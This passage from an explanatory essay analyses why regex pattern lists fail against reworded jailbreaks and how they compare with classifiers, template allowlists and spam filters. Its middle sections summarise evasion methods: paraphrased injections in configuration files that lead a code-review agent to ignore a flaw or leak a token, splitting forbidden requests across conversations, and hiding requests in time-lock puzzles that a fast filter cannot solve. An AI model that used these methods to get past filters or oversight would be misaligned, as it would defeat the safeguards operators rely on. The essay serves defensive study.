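Running the list first doesn't save much computing either. In this example it matches 959 messages out of 100,000, so the classifier still has to read the other 99%. Running the classifier only on messages that match the list would use much less computing, but the classifier would never see the attacks that the list misses. Cunningham and colleagues put a small classifier in front of a large one in this way, but they set the small one to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which a pattern list can't do. Munirathinam's rules caught one of the 60 attacks in deepset's test, so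 a classifier behind those rules would never have received the other 59.

A better arrangement is to choose how to handle a match separately for each rule. A narrow rule, such as one for forged message markers, can block a message outright. A broad rule, such as Zeph's for any mention of developer mode, can send the message to a slower, more thorough classifier, which may be able to distinguish a question about a phone's developer mode from a jailbreak. Messages that match no rule go to the ordinary classifier.

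A classifier also takes longer to update than a list, because it needs new examples, training and a new check for false alarms. An operator could therefore block a new prompt with a temporary rule, generate variants of the prompt to train the classifier, and remove the rule later if it causes trouble. Peng and colleagues' results support this order, because their regexes worked well on familiar prompts and their classifier worked better on altered ones.

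### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

An operator or developer who finds a new jailbreak has to decide how urgently to respond. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the first version of a rating system. According to Kumari, it aims to provide a common way to measure attempts to bypass models' cybersecurity safeguards.

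Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* explains the four scores, each from 0 to 3. The first two concern severity and the others concern likelihood:

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attacks similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
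| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A beginner can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. For instance, a jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline may score zero for gain, since criminals already sell that service.

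A famous developer-mode prompt would score 3 for ease of discovery, and perhaps nearly as much for ease of deployment. But if a modern model refuses it, the capability gain is zero. A small open model may comply with the prompt but give an attacker only what other free tools already offer, so the gain would probably be zero there too.

According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum still expects developers to deal with jailbreaks rated zero through their usual policies and security practices. The ratings also go out of date, because they depend on a comparison with the models and tools available at the time. A jailbreak that offers a real advantage in 2026 might offer none in 2028.

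Anthropic had proposed a very similar system in July 2026, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether the company helped write the Forum's version. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then. The ratings cover only cyberattacks, so they would not apply to the chemical and biological questions in Anthropic's classifier tests, or to an injection that makes a bookshop recommend its competitor.

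## Why rewording defeats a fixed list

Pattern lists did badly against rewording in nearly every test above, whoever wrote the rules. The common cause fits into a short argument:

1. A pattern list tests characters. It can block one message and pass another that means the same thing.
2. A language model responds largely to meaning, so an attack usually still works after someone rewords it.
3. People can put one meaning into far more strings of characters than a list covers.
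4. So many rewordings of a listed attack will both get past the list and work on the model.

The first premise just describes the software. Normalisation changes which characters the rules receive, but the rules still compare only characters. The second and third premises are claims about models and language, and either could be false for a particular attack. The conclusion is only that such rewordings exist, and an attacker still has to find one.

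### Counting the wordings

Suppose an attack sentence has five slots, each with six interchangeable wordings. That makes 6⁵ = 7,776 possible sentences. A rule that lists three wordings per slot includes half of the vocabulary but matches only 3⁵ = 243 sentences, or about 3%, because a single unlisted wording in any slot prevents a match. Even a rule that lists five of the six wordings in every slot would match only 3,125 sentences, or about 40%.

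If a sentence has s slots with n possible wordings each, a rule that lists k of the wordings for each slot covers (k/n)ˢ of the possible sentences. OpenRouter's rule covers 640 phrases because it combines the wordings listed for each slot, but every slot with missing wordings further reduces the fraction of sentences a rule covers.

The author can loosen the rule by requiring fewer slots. To see the cost, suppose that the three listed wordings for any one slot turn up in 5% of harmless messages, independently of the other slots:

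| What the rule requires | Attack sentences covered | Harmless messages matched, per million |
|---|---|---|
| All five slots | 243 (3%) | 0.3 |
| Four particular slots | 486 (6%) | 6 |
| Three particular slots | 972 (12.5%) | 125 |
| Two particular slots | 1,944 (25%) | 2,500 |
| One particular slot | 3,888 (50%) | 50,000 |
| Any three of the five slots | 3,888 (50%) | about 1,160 |

Each slot the author drops doubles the coverage and multiplies the false alarms by 20. The rule in the last row covers as many attacks as the one-slot rule with about 2% of the false alarms, which is a good argument for adding up points, as OWASP's scoring step does. But if one message in 1,000 is an attack, this rule still raises more than two false alarms for every attack it catches. The ratio would probably be worse on real text, because words such as "show" and "instructions" often occur together in honest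 requests.

Adding the missing wordings would help further, but someone has to think of every wording and every other way to build the sentence. If, for each slot, 10% of harmless messages contained at least one of its six wordings, a rule that listed them all and required a match in all five slots would cover all 7,776 sentences and match only ten harmless messages per million.

### Billions of sentences, and still not enough

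In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) came close to testing whether anyone can list every way to word a sentence. To grade machine translation better, they had people write down as many correct English translations of a sentence as possible. The annotators filled slots with interchangeable phrases, such as "prime minister", "PM" and "head of government", and put small slots inside larger ones. The test used 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences averaging 24 words, and each annotator needed two hours or more per sentence.

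Combining everyone's work gave a median of 21 billion translations for an Arabic sentence and 26 billion for a Chinese one, but these sets often lacked the translation that another person had produced independently. On average, 19% of the words in such a translation had to be edited for Arabic, and 34% for Chinese, to match the nearest one in the set. That is roughly five and eight words in a 24-word sentence.

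These percentages don't carry over to jailbreaks. About half of the edits were trivial, such as an optional "the", or "this" in place of "that", and a regex that allows gaps could handle some of them. An attack phrase is also much shorter than 24 words, and a rule only has to find one listed phrase somewhere in a long prompt. Still, if several careful people can spend hours on one sentence and miss what the next person writes, a developer who spends ten minutes adding synonyms to a regex will miss many rewordings.

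### Does a reworded attack still work?

Testing the second premise requires rewording an attack and keeping everything else the same. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) did this in *GitInject*, as a side check in a study of AI agents that review proposed changes to software. They used two attacks, one meant to make the agent overlook a security flaw and the other to make it reveal an access token. They put each attack in two places, the description of the proposed change and a configuration file submitted with it. The agent loads that file as if the project's owner had written it.

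Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ten paraphrases for each combination, varying the phrasing, the order of the sections and the harmless text around the attack. All 20 paraphrases in configuration files worked and all 20 in descriptions failed, the same results as the originals.

This check was small, with each paraphrase run once on one model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) in one workflow. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, based on the kind of 95% interval that Isbarov and colleagues use elsewhere. The paraphrases also didn't have to get past a filter, and a writer who has to avoid certain words may end up with a weaker prompt.

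Changing an attack's text can weaken it, because models respond to style and labels as well as meaning. Typos apparently weakened some of the 2023 jailbreaks, and a change of notation weakened Crawford and McClure's files. Reworded attacks still work often enough to matter, but an attacker can't count on every rewording to work.

In the *GitInject* check, the outcome depended on the attack's location, not its wording. That suggests a defence that ignores wording. When Isbarov and colleagues deleted all files of the relevant type before the agent started work, three of nine attacks succeeded, down from all nine. The agent also failed one of five ordinary review tasks that it had managed before. Rewording the files can't defeat this defence, because they are deleted whatever they contain.

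### Could a filter judge meaning instead?

The obvious remedy is a filter that tests meaning instead of characters. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this semantic censorship, as opposed to the syntactic censorship of a pattern list, and argues that it has limits too.

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs, applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. No filter can therefore correctly determine from the code of every program whether it is malicious.

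The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers and messages of limited length. The theorem also allows for a filter that classifies most programs correctly and rejects the ones it can't classify.

Their second result does cover messages of limited length, but only for filters on the model's output. It rests on three assumptions:

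- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.
- The filter doesn't know which codes the user knows.

Some code turns a forbidden text into a permitted one, such as a particular weather report. Nothing in the report shows whether the user knows that code, so the filter has to block the report. The same is true of every other permitted text, so a consistent filter must either block everything or permit everything.

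This standard is very strict, since a filter fails if it passes a weather report that could be a secret message. A user would also need to know the forbidden text already to design a code that turns it into a particular report. Glukhov and colleagues therefore expect real attackers to use general methods such as encryption. Encrypted text looks like nonsense, and an operator could block nonsense, but this would also block some honest requests involving encoded files.

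The proof doesn't cover input filters or filters that judge the question and answer together, such as Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier. Glukhov and colleagues also didn't consider filters that use the model's internal signals, such as Cunningham and colleagues' probes.

A user can get past both pattern lists and semantic filters by asking for several harmless parts in separate conversations and putting them together afterwards. A filter that checks each conversation separately finds no forbidden text. This works only if the user knows how the parts fit together, which may be most of the difficulty.

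### Listing what is allowed

Glukhov and colleagues also describe two defences that avoid these problems. One is a short list of approved message templates. An email assistant might accept only requests such as "Please schedule a meeting with [Attendees] for [Date] at [Time]", with the details stored separately. The system blocks everything else, so an attacker gains nothing from the huge number of ways to reword a request. The list is also short enough for the operator to check every template in advance.

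Honest users also word things differently. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a language model could pick the template closest to what the user typed. An attacker might still trick it into picking the wrong template, but the result would be one of the approved requests. But the assistant then can't do anything its designers didn't foresee. That limit may be acceptable in an assistant that books meetings, but it would ruin a general chatbot.

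The other defence is access control, which assigns a trust level to each user, tool and file. A tool carries out an instruction only if its source is trusted at least as much as the tool, whatever the instruction says.

### When the model can outthink the filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies input filters that have less computing power than the model. Its proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve.

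In the puzzle they use, the solver squares a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. With n = 33, a start of 2 and five squarings, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the solution is 4. Whoever made the puzzle knows that 33 = 3 × 11, which allows a shortcut:

- Five squarings raise 2 to the power 2⁵ = 32.
- Because (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, the maker can replace 32 with its remainder after dividing by 20, which is 12.
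- 2¹² = 4,096, which also leaves 4 after dividing by 33.

The shortcut saves nothing here, but with enormous primes and a billion squarings it saves almost all the work. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help.

An attacker can encrypt a harmful request using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. The attacker then has a language model write an innocent-looking prompt, using these digits in place of the random numbers it would normally use to choose among likely next words. The target model works backwards from the prompt to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the target model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell this prompt from a harmless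 one.

The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied enough, and that the filter is significantly faster than the model and can't use the model's internals. It also requires a target model built to look for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before, citing the theft of over $60 million from the Ethereum blockchain in 2016.

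Still, the theorem proves only that some models defeat every such filter. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that no external filter can make a model safe, which goes beyond what they show about ordinary chat models. Two kinds of filter also remain possible, one that uses the model's internals and one with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the second would cost about as much as the model, and that someone would then have to make sure the filter was safe.

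An ordinary synonym can defeat a pattern list, so neither theorem is needed to explain why these lists fail. The theorems matter more to anyone who hopes a more sophisticated filter will solve the problem completely.

### Attackers who don't reword

Many people never try another wording. The 2023 collection contains large families of prompts that people copied almost word for word, and a rule can stop those copies as long as they circulate. Rewording also takes some skill. Even in the *HyTER* test's translations, some combinations of supposedly interchangeable phrases were ungrammatical.

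A determined attacker can keep trying, though. If a list covered 90% of the rewordings an attacker might choose, ten independent attempts would get at least one past it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Any that got past would still have to work on the model. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so an operator who logs failed tool calls may notice them early. A run of blocked messages from one account could also alert the operator.

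An operator can also add a new phrase to the list within hours. This helps more when the operator adds phrases faster than attackers change them. Email filtering has a much longer record of the same problem.

### What happened to spam rules

SpamAssassin is an open-source email filter that relies heavily on regexes. Each match adds to a message's score, and the filter treats the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, much like the "any three" rule above. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six releases on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010, using only the rules that check a message's content. The rules changed quickly:

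| Release | Rules | Added since the previous one | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 655 | – | – |
| July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 |
| June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 |
| June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 |
| January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 |
| June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 |

More than half of the 2002 rules were gone nine months later. The new rules in each release also matched less spam after the release came out, except for those of 2009, which were too recent to judge. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Its developers had written rules for the spam they knew, and spammers then changed their messages.

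For about 60% of the spam from 2010, the newest release of SpamAssassin matched the most rules, but an older release matched more on the rest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were still using old bulk-mail software or thought that their old tricks worked. Spam that hid its text with HTML tricks declined after SpamAssassin added rules against it in 2004. Illegal characters in subject lines became more common after a rule against them appeared in 2003, and declined only after 2008. Irwin and Friedman drew the same distinction between techniques that die out and techniques that coexist with the filter in *Spam Construction Trends*, a study of 169,274 spam emails.

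A single rule can last a long time. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows a rule that looked for one format of the marker that separates the parts of an email. The rule matched 17% of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail, and eight months after its release it still caught a good portion of spam. The writer chose it to show that very successful rules can last, so it isn't typical. He suspected that many spammers used pirated software they couldn't update, and that SpamAssassin was a less attractive target than a large provider such as AOL.

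People who paste a famous jailbreak without understanding it are much like spammers using pirated software. The spam rule, however, matched something the software had produced, which a spammer might never have looked at. Anyone can see the wording of a jailbreak and change it in a minute.

Constant updating seems to have kept SpamAssassin useful. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project, found that SpamAssassin stayed about as effective over two years while both it and spam changed. This is weak evidence that updating keeps pattern lists useful, because SpamAssassin also uses trained filters and lists of known spam sources.

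A spam filter can also miss more than a jailbreak filter and still be useful. If it stops 95% of a million advertisements, the spammer loses most of the audience. A jailbreaker may need only one forbidden answer, and can share the wording that produced it with others.
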